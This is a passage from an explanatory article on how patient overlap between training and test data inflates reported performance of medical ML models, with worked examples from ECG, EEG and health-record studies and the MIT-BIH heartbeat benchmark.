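A more common control shuffles the labels between recordings, so recordings from the same patient can get different labels. This control can't reveal patient overlap. The table shows both shuffles for the eight patients, with D for diseased and H for healthy. The shuffle by patient is the one described above, and the shuffle by recording is an invented example.

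| Patient | By patient: training | By patient: test | By recording: training | By recording: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D | D | D | H |
| 2 | H | H | D | D |
| 3 | H | H | H | D |
| 4 | D | D | H | H |
| 5 | D | D | D | H |
| 6 | H | H | H | H |
| 7 | H | H | D | D |
| 8 | D | D | H | D |

Suppose again that a model recognises all eight patients and repeats the label it learned for each. It gets all eight test recordings right after the shuffle by patient but only four after the shuffle by recording. Four is about what we would expect, because shuffling by recording breaks the link between patient and label, so recognising the patient no longer helps. If a patient's training recording has one of the eight D labels, seven of the other 15 labels are D, so the test recording has a 47% probability of also being D. After this shuffle, the score falls to about chance whether every test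 patient is in the training set or none of them is.

Shuffling labels by recording can expose another kind of error, in which developers use the test labels to build the model. For example, if they select features on all the data and repeat the selection after each shuffle, the score may stay above chance, as it did in Baygin and colleagues' experiment with random labels.

This matters for Altman's study, which looks for Wolff-Parkinson-White (WPW) syndrome, an extra electrical pathway in the heart present from birth. Only 142 of the 66,951 ECGs have this label. Under the heading "No detectable leakage", Altman reports that the performance of every feature-based detector fell sharply when the labels were shuffled. The best detector's average precision dropped from 0.718 to 0.002. Average precision measures how well a model ranks the rare positive cases above the rest, and a random ranking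 scores about the share of positives in the data, which here is also 0.002.

Altman writes only that "the labels are shuffled" and does not mention keeping a patient's recordings together. Altman could not have done so for the Chinese half of the data, because the files carry no patient identifiers and every recording is treated as a separate patient. The collapse is therefore expected with or without shared patients. Altman also points out that with only five shuffles per detector, the p-value could not have been lower than about 0.17. Better evidence against overlap comes from the German half, which Altman split using real patient identifiers, and from a search that found no near-identical pairs among the 142 WPW recordings.

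The shuffling test did not expose another problem, which Altman measured separately. Altman had selected features on all the development folds before cross-validation, and in two related models this raised average precision by 0.11 to 0.13. The detectors that passed the shuffling test were built with the same kind of selection, so their scores are probably somewhat too high as well. Passing the test rules out a procedure that scores well on arbitrary labels, but "no detectable leakage" is too broad a description of the result.

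### Training a model to name the patient

A quicker check is to have the model predict the patient's identity, instead of the diagnosis, from the same signals. If it can identify the patient in test recordings, it could in principle infer the diagnosis from identity alone. Cavallo and colleagues used this check, as did Illarionov and Khudorozhkov.

*When Certificates Fail* (2026) trained a linear probe to identify 15 people from an encoder's outputs for their EEGs, and tested it on separate sessions so that it could not rely on matching background noise within one session. The probe identified the correct person 48% of the time, compared with 6.7% for guessing. As a control, the researchers shuffled the identities and retrained the probe, and its accuracy fell to 6.6–6.7%. The original result therefore came from real differences between people rather than from the probe's flexibility or an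 unequal number of segments per person.

A positive result shows that identity is available to a model, but not that the diagnostic score depends on it. Identity is also present in the outputs of models that researchers test correctly. When Lin and colleagues fine-tuned the EEG encoders described earlier, differences between people came to account for more of the variation in the outputs, with increases of 10 to 63 percentage points across every encoder and dataset. A negative result can also mislead, because a stronger classifier might have detected identity.

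### Comparing seen and unseen patients

The simplest way to estimate the gap in the inflation formula is to score a finished model separately on seen and unseen patients. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) did something similar with a public dementia dataset. It used a list from the dataset's authors to remove 65 of the 237 test recordings because of patient overlap, without retraining anything. On the remaining 172, a classifier using conventional EEG features scored 0.717 and one using a pretrained encoder scored 0.565. With the overlapping recordings included, the conventional classifier's lead was about five percentage points larger, so overlap may have exaggerated the difference between the methods.

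Removing test recordings from patients who also appear in the training set changes the mix of patients in the test set. Researchers can avoid this by scoring the same test recordings with two models, one trained with the test patients' other recordings and one trained without them.

*Repeated-Measure Leakage, Distribution Shift, and Reliability under Partial Observation* (2026) tested a recurrent neural network for numerical prediction on 54 people, with and without a different recording of the same person in the training data. Including the other recording reduced the normalised squared error from 0.218 to 0.156, or by 29%. The model had not seen any part of the test recording in either case, so the improvement cannot come from segments that overlap in time.

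The same study separated these two effects in a larger comparison. The error was 0.123 when segments were split at random, 0.139 when training and test segments came from the same recordings but did not overlap in time, and 0.196 when the test patients were entirely new. Overlapping segments account for less than a quarter of the total difference, so removing near-duplicates while keeping the same patients in the training and test data would leave most of the inflation.

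Hendel (2026), in *Auditing Identity and Timing Signals in Operational Logs*, made the comparison without enlarging the training set, since a larger training set could improve the model by itself. Hendel replaced some rows from other patients with rows from the test patients and kept the number of positive and negative examples equal. The task was to predict from hourly intensive-care records whether sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, would begin within 12 hours.

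Such records have many gaps because staff do not measure everything every hour. Hendel compared several methods of filling them. For each method, Hendel also tested how well a separate classifier could detect whether two hours of data came from the same patient. The table gives the AUROC for that identity test and for predicting sepsis.

| How gaps are filled | Identity test | Sepsis, patients shared | Sepsis, new patients | Gap (before rounding) |
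|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left empty | 0.916 | 0.724 | 0.694 | 0.031 |
| Last value repeated for up to 6 hours | 0.946 | 0.816 | 0.706 | 0.110 |
| Estimated by regression | 0.978 | 0.808 | 0.734 | 0.074 |
| Last value repeated without limit | 0.993 | 0.887 | 0.740 | 0.147 |

Patients were easy to identify in every version, but the gap ranged from 0.031 to 0.147 and did not exactly follow the identity score. Regression made patients easier to identify than repeating values for six hours did, but it produced a smaller gap. How well a model identifies patients is therefore a poor guide to the size of the inflation.

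The table also shows that overlap can lead developers to choose the wrong method. With shared patients, six-hour repetition and regression look about equally good, but on new patients regression is better by 0.028. Repeating values without limit looks better than leaving the gaps empty by 0.163 with shared patients, but the difference is 0.046 on new patients.

Even this comparison measures the effect of only one way of sharing patients. Hendel's random split could put a patient's later hours in the training set and earlier ones in the test set. In a second version, the training data included only those earlier hours of the test patients for which the outcome was already known. When values were repeated without limit, the gap fell from 0.151 with the random split to −0.007. Patients were as recognisable as before, but all those earlier hours had the label "no sepsis within 12 hours", so recognising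 a patient did not reveal what would happen next.

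## When testing on known patients is legitimate

Training on a patient's earlier data can be legitimate. A clinic that has followed someone for years can use that person's records to predict what will happen to them next. It becomes a mistake when researchers present the score as if it applied to people the model has never met, or when the training data include recordings from after the moment of prediction.

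### Which split copies which use

Saeb and colleagues recommend splitting the data by patient if the model will diagnose new people, by time if it will predict the future of known patients, and by site if it will be used at another clinic. Many hospitals need a mixture, because some of their patients are new and others return.

| Intended use | What the model can know about the person | Split that copies it |
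|---|---|---|
| Diagnose a new person | Nothing before the current recording | By patient |
| Predict a known person's future | Earlier recordings and outcomes | By time, with the same people on both sides |
| Serve a hospital where some patients return | Earlier data for returning patients only | By calendar date, with separate scores for new and returning patients |
| Move to another hospital | Nothing | By hospital |

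Rabinowicz and Rosset (2019), in *Cross-Validation for Correlated Data*, proved a general version of this rule. Cross-validation gives an unbiased estimate of the error if the test data have the same statistical relationship to the training data as future data will. Correlation between recordings therefore does not bias the estimate if the same correlation will exist when the model is used. Their proof covers squared error, and Yuval and Rosset (2025), in *Cross Validation for Correlated Data in Regression and Classification Models*, extended it to any error that is an average over single predictions.

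Yuval and Rosset use a model in which each measurement contains an effect of the person, an effect of the day and random noise. Suppose, for illustration, that the variances of these three parts are 4, 2 and 1. Suppose also that a prediction model has enough data to estimate exactly the effect of every person and day in its training set, and assumes an effect of zero for all others. Its expected squared error is then the sum of the variances of the parts it cannot estimate.

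| Test measurement | Split that produces it | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Known person, known day | Record-wise | 1 |
| Known person, new day | By time | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| New person, known day | Patient-wise, ignoring dates | 1 + 4 = 5 |
| New person, new day | Patient-wise and by time | 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 |

Future measurements come from new days, so the model's error in use would be 3 for known patients and 7 for new ones. The record-wise split underestimates both. The ordinary patient-wise split gives a much closer estimate of the error for new patients but still underestimates it somewhat, because the training set includes other people's measurements from the same days.

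Researchers can also keep the wrong split and correct its result. For predictions that are simply right or wrong, Yuval and Rosset's formula for the bias reduces to

error in use − cross-validated error = 2 (C_cv − C_use)

where C is the covariance between predicted and true labels, both coded 0 or 1. If half the patients are diseased and errors are equally common in both groups, an accuracy of 90% corresponds to a covariance of 0.20 and an accuracy of 75% to 0.125. Twice the difference is 0.15, the 15 points by which accuracy falls. The difficulty is that C_use is unknown. Yuval and Rosset estimate the bias by simulating data from a statistical model of how people differ, so the correction depends on that model being right. A patient-wise split needs no such model.

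The split can also affect which method looks best. *Evaluating machine learning models in non-standard settings* (2023) cites earlier work in which the ranking of learning methods changed between tests on known groups and tests on new ones.

### The 2017 exchange

Max Little and Gaël Varoquaux reviewed Saeb and colleagues' paper before publication. *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies* contains their views and a reply from Saeb and colleagues. Little's objection has four premises.

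**Recordings can cluster by person and still be independent.** Little imagines each recording as the result of two random draws, first of a person and then of a value from that person's own distribution. Under this model, values cluster by person but no recording affects another, so a random split leaves the training and test sets independent. In support, Little cites voice recordings from people with Parkinson's disease, in which the correlation between a person's successive values averaged only 0.06.

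This model is coherent, but it draws every recording from the same set of people, so it describes future recordings from those people. In that case Rabinowicz and Rosset's theorem supports Little, because random cross-validation is unbiased provided that time makes no difference. The model does not describe diagnosis, where the next recording comes from someone outside the set. The low correlation does not fix this. It shows that a person's values do not drift together over time, but they can still centre on a personal average that identifies the person. In Saeb and colleagues' walking-speed example, nothing drifts, yet every person is recognisable.

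If people differ, a patient-wise split tests a model on a different distribution from the one it was trained on. Little shows this for one feature of the voice data, whose distribution differed significantly between each person and all the others. Standard theory assumes that training and test data have the same distribution, so Little concludes that patient-wise testing does not reliably estimate the error on new data.

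Varoquaux replies that "new data" can mean data from new patients or future data from patients whose past is known. If the model is for new patients, the evaluation should estimate the expected error averaged over all possible patients, and all of a patient's data must stay on one side of the train-test split. If it is for predicting the future of known patients, the evaluation should estimate the expected error conditional on the patient's identity, and each patient should have data on both sides.

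Varoquaux's distinction answers the objection. The next patient to arrive will also differ from everyone in the training set, so a test that includes this difference is realistic. Only the population from which the people come has to match. Saeb and colleagues state this condition in their reply, where they say that participants must be a random sample of the patients for whom the model is intended. However, Little correctly notes that leaving out one person at a time can give very variable results when a study has few people. Varoquaux also advises against this method and recommends repeated splits with 10% to 20% of the data in each test set.

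Little offers underfitting as another explanation for the gap between the two kinds of score. A patient-wise split may remove from the training data a pattern that appears in only one person, so the model can't learn it. But a model in real use has no data from a new patient either, so most of this handicap belongs in the estimate. Only a small part is artificial, because each round of cross-validation trains the model on fewer people than the final version will use.

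Chaibub Neto and colleagues later showed with a permutation test that underfitting alone cannot explain the gap. Researchers can also reduce underfitting by recruiting more people, since a larger group is less likely to lack an important pattern.

Some researchers report results both on held-out subjects and on random splits of the samples. Chopra, Moroni and colleagues (2021), in *Whole blood gene expression within days after total-body irradiation*, predicted whether irradiated minipigs would survive, using three blood samples from each of 24 animals. They tested on each of the 276 possible pairs of held-out animals and on 276 random, record-wise splits of the samples. With nine genes, their best model reached about 95% accuracy on held-out animals, and the random splits gave equal or higher accuracies across the gene sets they compared. Chopra and colleagues call it best practice to report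 both because, they argue, random splits overestimate performance and testing on held-out animals underestimates it. They cite Chaibub Neto and colleagues for this, but Chaibub Neto and colleagues recommend avoiding record-wise splits.

The true accuracy for a new animal doesn't have to lie between the two figures either. Training on 22 animals instead of 24 should lower the estimate only slightly, but Chopra and colleagues chose the gene set that scored best on those same splits, which would raise it.

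**The confound, rather than the split, is at fault.** Little argues that researchers should find the confound and fix it, because changing the split leaves it in place. For example, an age difference between patients and healthy participants remains after a patient-wise split, and readers may trust the result because the split looks correct. Varoquaux agrees that changing the split cannot remove a confound, but says it can measure the confound's effect.

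This premise holds for every use, but it does not justify a record-wise score, because researchers can correct the age imbalance and still split by patient. Little suggests running both splits and investigating any unexpected discrepancy. The record-wise score is then useful as a warning sign, though it does not estimate performance on new patients.

### Why a random split rarely suits known patients either

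Saeb and colleagues add that a random record-wise split is wrong even for predicting a known patient's future. For example, a patient may have a normal ECG in 2021 and atrial fibrillation in 2023 and 2025. A random split can put the 2021 and 2025 recordings in the training set and the 2023 recording in the test set. The model may then match the test recording to the patient and repeat the 2025 diagnosis, which had not yet been made in 2023.

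In Hendel's intensive-care experiment, the advantage from having the same patients in the training and test data disappeared once the model could no longer train on those patients' later hours. A random split does suit one unusual task, filling in labels that are missing at random from an existing archive, because later recordings are also available when the model is used.

In *SzCORE*, Dan, Pale and colleagues (2024) recommend testing models that detect epileptic seizures in EEGs according to their intended use. A model for any patient should be tested on people who are absent from its training data, while a model for one patient should be tested only on that patient's recordings from after the training data. Researchers can repeat this second test by moving forward through the patient's recordings. After each test, they add the tested period to the training data, and they can also drop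 the oldest period to keep the amount constant. Keeping it constant shows what a fixed amount of personal data achieves, while letting it grow simulates a device that keeps learning.

### Hospitals where patients return

The dispute now concerns models of electronic health records, which are timelines of diagnoses, drugs, test results and other events. Two 2026 studies come from the Hospital for Sick Children (SickKids) in Toronto. *Tokenization Tradeoffs in Structured EHR Foundation Models* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of converting events into model inputs. *PORTER* (Guo, Vettese and colleagues, 2026) describes events in words so that a model can be used across hospitals with different coding systems. In both studies, the researchers pretrained a model to predict the next event in a timeline, then froze it and trained probes for 74 tasks, such as predicting transfusions,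 abnormal laboratory results and death in hospital.

Both studies divide hospital admissions by date, not by patient:

| | *Tokenization Tradeoffs* | *PORTER* |
|---|---|---|
| Records begin | 2 June 2018 | 2 June 2018 |
| Training data end | 31 May 2023 | 31 December 2024 |
| Validation data end | 31 May 2024 | 31 March 2025 |
| Test data end | 7 May 2025 | 7 April 2026 |
| Admissions in all periods | 87,565 | 101,404 |
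| Patients in all periods | 51,242 | 58,426 |

In the tokenization study, a child who was in hospital in 2022 and again in early 2025 can supply data for both pretraining and testing. The researchers acknowledge this and defend it as realistic, since a hospital would train a model on past records and then apply it to new admissions, including some of the same patients.

The cut-offs prevent the model from learning from a child's later admissions. For each prediction in most tasks, the model also receives only events up to the end of the admission day, and the researchers exclude admissions in which the outcome has already occurred. Together, these rules remove the fault that Saeb and colleagues found in random splits. The model can still learn the histories of particular children, which the rules are not meant to prevent.

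The resulting score is an average over SickKids' own mix of new and returning children shortly after the cut-off. If the model does better on returning children, the score overstates its performance on new children. The main results do not separate the two groups, so they do not show by how much. Repeat admissions of children already in the cohort are common, making up about 41% of admissions in the tokenization study and 42% in *PORTER*. These figures cover all periods, so they do not give the share of test admissions with earlier data.

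A model could do better on returning children for two reasons. They have longer histories for it to use as input at prediction time, and those histories may also have been in its pretraining data. Only the second is patient overlap. The two can be separated in the SickKids data because the researchers assigned about 10% of patients to validation and did not use their events to pretrain the model. Comparing returning children in this group with other returning children would show how much the pretraining exposure adds, because both groups have histories the model can use as input.

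Other teams keep the test patients out of pretraining. *Scaling Recurrence-aware Foundation Models for Clinical Records via Next-Visit Prediction* (2026) divides 1,288,242 patients of a New York health system into 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing. Each patient has at least two visits, and the median is 21, so the test patients also have earlier records in the system. *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management* (2025) uses 80% of its data for pretraining and takes its prediction tasks from the other 20%, with no shared patients. Researchers with a large archive can therefore test a model on patients absent from pretraining and still give it those patients' medical histories.

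*PORTER*'s mean AUROC was 0.884 at SickKids in Toronto and 0.823 on records from Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. This drop does not measure the effect of patient overlap, because the Boston patients are adults, the hospital codes events differently and the comparison there covers 36 tasks instead of 74. The Boston score is also not restricted to new patients. None of them were in the Toronto pretraining data, but the researchers trained the probes on earlier Boston admissions, and the same people could return in the test period.

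### Predicting that nothing has changed

A time-based split can still overstate a model's performance, because much of a known patient's later record repeats the earlier one. Someone with diabetes will probably receive the same diagnosis code at the next visit, which is easy to predict. Rajamohan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Models for Clinical Records at Health System Scale*, warn that such repeats inflate scores unless researchers separate the first occurrence of a condition from later ones.

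DeMasi, Kording and Recht (2017), in *Meaningless comparisons lead to false optimism in medical machine learning*, studied a similar problem in smartphone apps that predict mood. Guessing that each person always has their own average mood explained more than 80% of the variance in some measures. Yet about 77% of the studies they reviewed compared their models only with a guess that was the same for everybody. DeMasi and colleagues propose a measure called user lift:

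user lift = error of always guessing the person's usual state − error of the model

Suppose a model that predicts whether a person is stressed is wrong on 10% of days. It looks excellent compared with a single guess for the whole population, which is wrong on 40% of days. But if guessing each person's usual state is wrong on only 12% of days, the model's improvement over that guess, called the user lift, is just two percentage points. For a fair test of future predictions, researchers should calculate each person's usual state from earlier data only.

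### Models adapted to one patient

Some models are meant to learn from the person they will monitor. A common procedure for heartbeat classifiers follows recommendations from the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), a standards body. It lets developers tune a classifier on the first five minutes of a patient's recording. In the MIT-BIH database, where recordings last half an hour, this leaves 25 minutes for testing.

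*Real-Time Patient-Specific ECG Classification by 1D Self-Operational Neural Networks* (2021) describes a typical design, in which each patient gets a separate classifier trained on 245 heartbeats from a shared pool plus the patient's own first five minutes, usually 500 to 700 beats in total. *LSTM-Based ECG Classification for Continuous Monitoring on Personal Wearable Devices* (2018) also combines shared and personal data, and excludes the first five minutes of every recording from the test. These patients appear in both the training and test data, but a device that starts with a five-minute calibration would have the same data to train on.

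The score applies only if the device gets that calibration, including the labels. In these studies, experts had already labelled every beat. A wearable device would need someone to label each new user's first five minutes, and a healthy user might have no abnormal beats in them. *A Personalized Zero-Shot ECG Arrhythmia Monitoring System* (2022) addresses the lack of abnormal beats by training each user's classifier only on that user's normal beats from those minutes. Any abnormal beats from the same period go into the test set.

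The 25 test minutes also immediately follow the five training minutes, with the same electrodes in the same positions. In the earlier table of errors, this test falls under a known person on a known day. It shows how well a calibration works for the rest of a session, but not whether it will still work a week later. Developers who want a device to keep its calibration need to test it on a later recording. The same applies to blood-pressure monitors that users calibrate with a cuff.

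### Reporting two scores and a total

Suppose a hospital trains an ECG model on data up to the end of 2025 and tests it on 1,000 ECGs from 2026. Of these, 400 come from returning patients, who also have an ECG in the training data, and 600 come from new patients. The model is right for 352 of the 400 and 468 of the 600.

| Group | ECGs | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returning patients | 400 | 352 | 88% |
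| New patients | 600 | 468 | 78% |
| All | 1,000 | 820 | 82% |

The total is the weighted average 0.4 × 88% + 0.6 × 78% = 82%. This is a fair summary for the hospital as long as 40% of its ECGs come from patients in the training data. With the same two accuracies, a clinic where that share is 10% could expect 79%. A different hospital with no patients in the training data could expect 78% at best, assuming its patients and equipment are similar.

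The share also changes over time. Someone who first visits in 2026 and returns in 2027 is a returning patient for the hospital but still new to the model unless the hospital retrains it. The weights should therefore reflect who has data from before the training cut-off.

Sensitivity needs different weights because it depends only on diseased cases. If 100 of the 1,000 ECGs show the disease and 60 of those come from returning patients, sensitivities of 0.85 for returning patients and 0.70 for new ones combine to 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.70 = 0.79. Weighting by returning patients' 40% share of all ECGs would wrongly give 0.76. The overall AUROC is not an average of the two groups' AUROCs, so the hospital should calculate it directly from all 1,000 ECGs.

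## Heartbeat and heart-attack classification on small ECG databases

Researchers have tested many heartbeat classifiers on the same 48 recordings, some with record-wise splits and others with patient-wise splits. A few have scored the same model both ways, and their results show how much patient overlap can inflate reported performance when a database has many beats from few people.

### The MIT-BIH database and its five beat classes

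The MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database dates from 1980 and was the first generally available set of standard recordings for testing arrhythmia detectors. Its creators took 48 half-hour excerpts from a collection of about 4,000 day-long recordings made at Boston's Beth Israel Hospital between 1975 and 1979. According to Moody and Mark, 23 excerpts were picked at random and the other 25 were chosen because they contain uncommon but clinically important arrhythmias. The excerpts come from 47 people. Two cardiologists independently checked the beat labels in each excerpt and settled disagreements by consensus.

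The AAMI's testing standard groups 15 types of beat into five classes. The table gives the number of beats in each class, from *A Systematic Review of ECG Arrhythmia Classification* (Silva, Silva and colleagues, 2025). DS1 and DS2 are the training and test sets of the patient-wise division described below. The ventricles are the heart's main pumping chambers.

| Class | Contents | All recordings | DS1 (training) | DS2 (test) |
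|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | Normal beats, including those with a bundle branch block (a fault in the wiring to one ventricle) | 90,631 | 45,866 | 44,259 |
| S | Supraventricular ectopic beats, which come early and start above the ventricles | 2,781 | 944 | 1,837 |
| V | Ventricular ectopic beats, which start in the ventricles | 7,236 | 3,788 | 3,221 |
| F | Fusion beats, in which a normal and a ventricular beat merge | 803 | 415 | 388 |
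| Q | Beats from a pacemaker and unclassifiable beats | 8,043 | 8 | 7 |
| Total | | 109,494 | 51,021 | 49,712 |

Suppose a researcher puts a random 80% of beats in the training set. An average recording has about 2,280 beats, so it supplies roughly 1,820 for training and 460 for testing. The probability that at least one of the two beats next to a test beat is in the training set is 1 − 0.2² = 96%. So for nearly every test beat, the model has trained on a beat from the same person and electrodes, recorded about a second earlier or later.

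### A patient-wise division that splits one patient

In 2004, de Chazal and colleagues proposed a patient-wise division that researchers still use. They separated odd-numbered from even-numbered recordings, then swapped some to balance the classes. This gave two sets of 22 recordings, DS1 for training and DS2 for testing. They left out recordings 102, 104, 107 and 217, which contain paced beats, as the AAMI recommends. Nearly all class Q beats are paced, so only 15 remain, and many studies ignore the class.

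The division still puts one patient in both sets, because recordings 201 and 202 come from the same person, but 201 is in DS1 and 202 is in DS2. Silva and colleagues point this out, but other researchers have missed it. Mousavi, Afghah and Acharya (2018), in *Inter- and Intra-Patient ECG Heartbeat Classification For Arrhythmia Detection*, write that the division removes any concern about shared patients. Mommen, Keuninckx and colleagues (2026), in *Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks as Lightweight Hardware Classifiers*, still use the original lists.

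The simplest correction is to leave recording 202 out of the test set, which needs no retraining if the researcher has saved the predictions for each recording. Removing 201 from the training set requires retraining but keeps the test set the same as in earlier studies. A third option is to move one recording so that both are in the same set. *Dynamic heart rate variability for classification of arrhythmia burden* (2026) removed one of the pair. *A Compact LSTM-SVM Fusion Model for Long-Duration Cardiovascular Diseases Detection* (2023) used a new split with both in the training set, but its test set has only seven recordings.

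None of these studies measured how much the flaw changes a score, but the inflation formula gives a rough limit. Recording 202 is one of 22 in DS2, so it holds about 4.5% of the test beats. If the overlap raised accuracy on that recording by 20 points, overall accuracy would rise by only 0.9 points. The effect on a rare class could be larger if recording 202 contained many of that class's beats.

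### The same classifiers under both splits

*DeepArrhythmia* (Li, Fang and colleagues, May 2026) compared the two splits using a neural network that Limam and Precioso had published in 2017. When trained on DS1 and tested on DS2, the network detected 9.7% of supraventricular ectopic beats and 0.5% of fusion beats, or about two of the 388 fusion beats in DS2. Under a random split of the beats, recall was 90.0% and 87.5%, respectively.

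*ECG Heartbeat classification using deep transfer learning with Convolutional Neural Network* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar result for a network by Kachuee and colleagues (2018), whose paper used only a random split. Cao and colleagues rebuilt the network and tested it under both splits. Its recall for fusion beats was 93.8% under the random split and 1.3% on DS2. Mousavi and colleagues also list scores under both splits for three older classifiers, by Song and colleagues (2005), Yu and Chou (2008) and Ye and colleagues (2010). The table compares all five classifiers.

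| Classifier | Scores from | Accuracy, random split | Accuracy, DS2 | S recall, random split | S recall, DS2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Mousavi and colleagues | 98.7% | 76.3% | 86.4% | 27.0% |
| Yu and Chou | Mousavi and colleagues | 95.4% | 75.2% | 73.8% | 1.8% |
| Ye and colleagues | Mousavi and colleagues | 96.5% | 75.2% | 72.4% | 3.2% |
| Limam and Precioso | Li and colleagues | – | 83.9% | 90.0% | 9.7% |
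| Kachuee and colleagues | Cao and colleagues | 93.1% | 81.2% | 82.6% | 0.0% |

Labelling every beat in DS2 as normal would give an accuracy of 89%, which is higher than any of the five classifiers achieved. A classifier can score below this and still have learned something, because a model that looks for abnormal beats will mislabel some normal ones. In Cao and colleagues' test, for example, recall for ventricular beats was higher on DS2 than under the random split, at 92.4% compared with 82.3%. But precision, the share of beats assigned to a class that really belong to it, fell from 96.6% to 30.9%. The network labelled about 9,600 beats in DS2 as ventricular, but only about 3,000 of those were ventricular.

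Patient overlap may explain only part of the difference between the splits. Cao and colleagues' random split put 2,223 supraventricular beats in the training set, compared with 944 in DS1, so the network had more examples to learn from. The random split also included the paced recordings, which DS1 and DS2 leave out. More training examples alone are unlikely to raise recall from zero to more than 80%, but they could explain part of the increase. A cleaner comparison would keep the training set the same size, as Hendel did with intensive-care records.

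### Why the rare classes gain most

Li and colleagues explain why the rare beats are hard to detect in new patients. A supraventricular ectopic beat has nearly the same shape as a normal one and differs mainly in its timing and in the P wave, the small bump before the main spike. A fusion beat blends a normal and a ventricular beat, so its shape probably depends on how both look in that patient. Under a random split, the model can match a rare test beat to others from the same patient in the training data.

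Patient overlap raises recall less for normal beats because the model already recognises most of them in new patients. In Cao and colleagues' test, recall for normal beats rose from 84.5% on DS2 to 94.3% under the random split. Recall for supraventricular beats had more room to rise because it was zero on DS2.

Overall accuracy reflects little of this effect. If the recall figures from Li and colleagues' random split applied to the beats in DS2, the network would correctly label about 1,475 more supraventricular beats and 338 more fusion beats. Recall would rise by more than 80 points in both classes, but these extra correct labels would add only 3.6 points to accuracy because the two classes make up so little of the test set.

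Developers can add a further error when they compensate for rare classes. A common method, SMOTE, creates artificial examples by combining similar real ones. If developers apply it before splitting the data, an artificial training beat may be partly a copy of a test beat. Mousavi and colleagues criticised an earlier study for testing on artificial data of this kind, and created their own artificial beats only after splitting.

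### One patient with nearly all the beats of one type

Rare beats also tend to come from few people. ECGBench's *St Petersburg INCART 12-Lead Arrhythmia Database* describes a Russian collection of 75 half-hour recordings from 32 patients, with 175,907 labelled beats. Normal beats occur in 73 recordings, but one type of escape beat (a late beat the heart produces when its usual trigger fails) occurs in only two.

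The most extreme case is right bundle branch block, in which the electrical signal reaches the right ventricle late. The collection has 3,174 beats of this type, and 3,166 of them come from two recordings of one patient, in which practically every beat has this form. The other eight are all in a third recording.

If one of the patient's two recordings is in the training set and the other is in the test set, a model that recognised this patient's beats would appear to detect right bundle branch block almost perfectly, because nearly all the examples of it came from this one person. Assigning each recording whole to one set does not prevent this. All but two of the 32 patients have more than one recording, so the split has to be by patient.

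A patient-wise split removes the inflation, but it cannot give a useful score for this type of beat. Whether the patient is in the training set or the test set, the other set has at most eight examples. A meaningful test would need more patients with the condition. Scores for the five standard classes don't reveal this problem, because those classes count these beats as normal.

### Heart-attack detection on the PTB database

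The difference between the two splits appears much smaller in a study of myocardial infarction, or heart attack. *Deep Learning for Cardiologist-level Myocardial Infarction Detection in Electrocardiograms* (Gupta, Huerta and colleagues, 2019) uses the PTB database, a German collection of 549 recordings from 290 people, including 148 patients with an infarction and 52 healthy people. The researchers trained a neural network to distinguish these two groups using ten seconds of ECG. They report an accuracy of 99.43% with a record-wise split and 97.83% with a patient-wise split, a difference of 1.6 points.

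These two figures are not comparable, however. The record-wise figure comes from a two-lead model and averages only the best 20 of 100 training runs. The average of all 100 was 94.67%. The patient-wise figure comes from a three-lead model and averages ten runs. With the same two leads as the record-wise model, patient-wise accuracy was 96.47%, higher than the record-wise average for all runs.

This does not mean that patient overlap lowered the score. Accuracy varied much more between the record-wise runs (standard deviation 4.04 points) than between the patient-wise ones (0.51 points), so the researchers may not have selected the runs in the same way. The study therefore does not reliably estimate the inflation.

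A fairly small effect would still be plausible. Using the limits derived earlier for an 80/20 split, between 47% and 75% of PTB test recordings would have another recording from the same patient in the training set. In MIT-BIH, a random split of beats means that practically every test beat has another beat from the same patient in the training set. Gupta and colleagues also kept each recording on one side of the split, so the model could not match a ten-second excerpt to another from the same recording. They add that a patient could be healthy in one recording and unhealthy in another, in which case recognising the patient could lead to the wrong answer.

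The high patient-wise accuracy also limits the possible inflation. If the model classifies 96.5% of new patients' recordings correctly, recognising a patient can add at most 3.5 percentage points. No more than 75% of test recordings have another recording from the same patient in the training set, so the inflation could not exceed about 2.7 points. This assumes that the patients in the study have about as many repeat recordings as those in the whole database, and that the test recordings that share a patient with the training set are no harder to classify for other reasons.

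### How many studies split by patient

Gupta and colleagues compare their record-wise result with 14 earlier ones on the same database, and note that none of those studies explicitly states which split it used. Silva and colleagues' review gives a broader picture of arrhythmia research. They examined 122 studies published between 2017 and 2024:

| Feature | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Used the MIT-BIH database | 96 | 78.7% |
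| Followed the AAMI standard | 68 | 55.7% |
| Split the data by patient | 37 | 30.3% |

Silva and colleagues chose 100 of the 122 studies by citation count, taking the 70 most cited papers and another ten from each of 2022, 2023 and 2024. The other 22 were on models for small devices. The figures therefore describe the most influential work better than the field as a whole. Among the 122, studies without patient-wise splits were generally more influential than those with them.

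The AAMI standard covers the classes, the databases and the measures to report, but not how to divide patients between training and testing. At least 31 of the 68 studies that followed it did not split by patient.

Even a study that includes a patient-wise test may lead with its record-wise score. Silva and colleagues describe a model for portable devices that was 98.26% accurate under a 70/30 split and 92.07% accurate under a patient-wise one. Their summary table marks the study as patient-wise but lists only the 98.26%. For another network in the review, the table gives both the record-wise score of 99.48% and the patient-wise score of 88.34%. Cao and colleagues report that Romdhane and Atri (2020) called their record-wise evaluation patient-wise. Readers therefore need to check which patients are in each set rather than rely on the label.

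Some studies still use random splits. *ECG-LDC* (July 2026) uses the AAMI classes but divides the MIT-BIH data at random, 70% for training and 30% for testing.

### Recent patient-wise results

Two studies from 2026 report accuracies of about 94% to 95% on DS2. Mommen and colleagues designed a very small classifier for low-power hardware such as pacemakers, and it reached 94.41% on four classes. They count some escape beats as supraventricular, whereas the standard counts them as normal, so their classes differ slightly from those in other studies.

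Li and colleagues built a system around a language model, with separate tools that locate and measure the beats in a ten-second segment. Its best versions had a micro-F1 of about 0.95. Micro-F1 equals accuracy when each beat has one true and one predicted label. F1 combines precision and recall, and macro-F1 averages it over the classes, so rare classes count as much as common ones. The highest macro-F1 was 0.593, compared with 0.523 for the best conventional classifier they tested. xECG, a pretrained ECG model from 2025, had a macro-F1 of 0.440 and a micro-F1 of 0.893.

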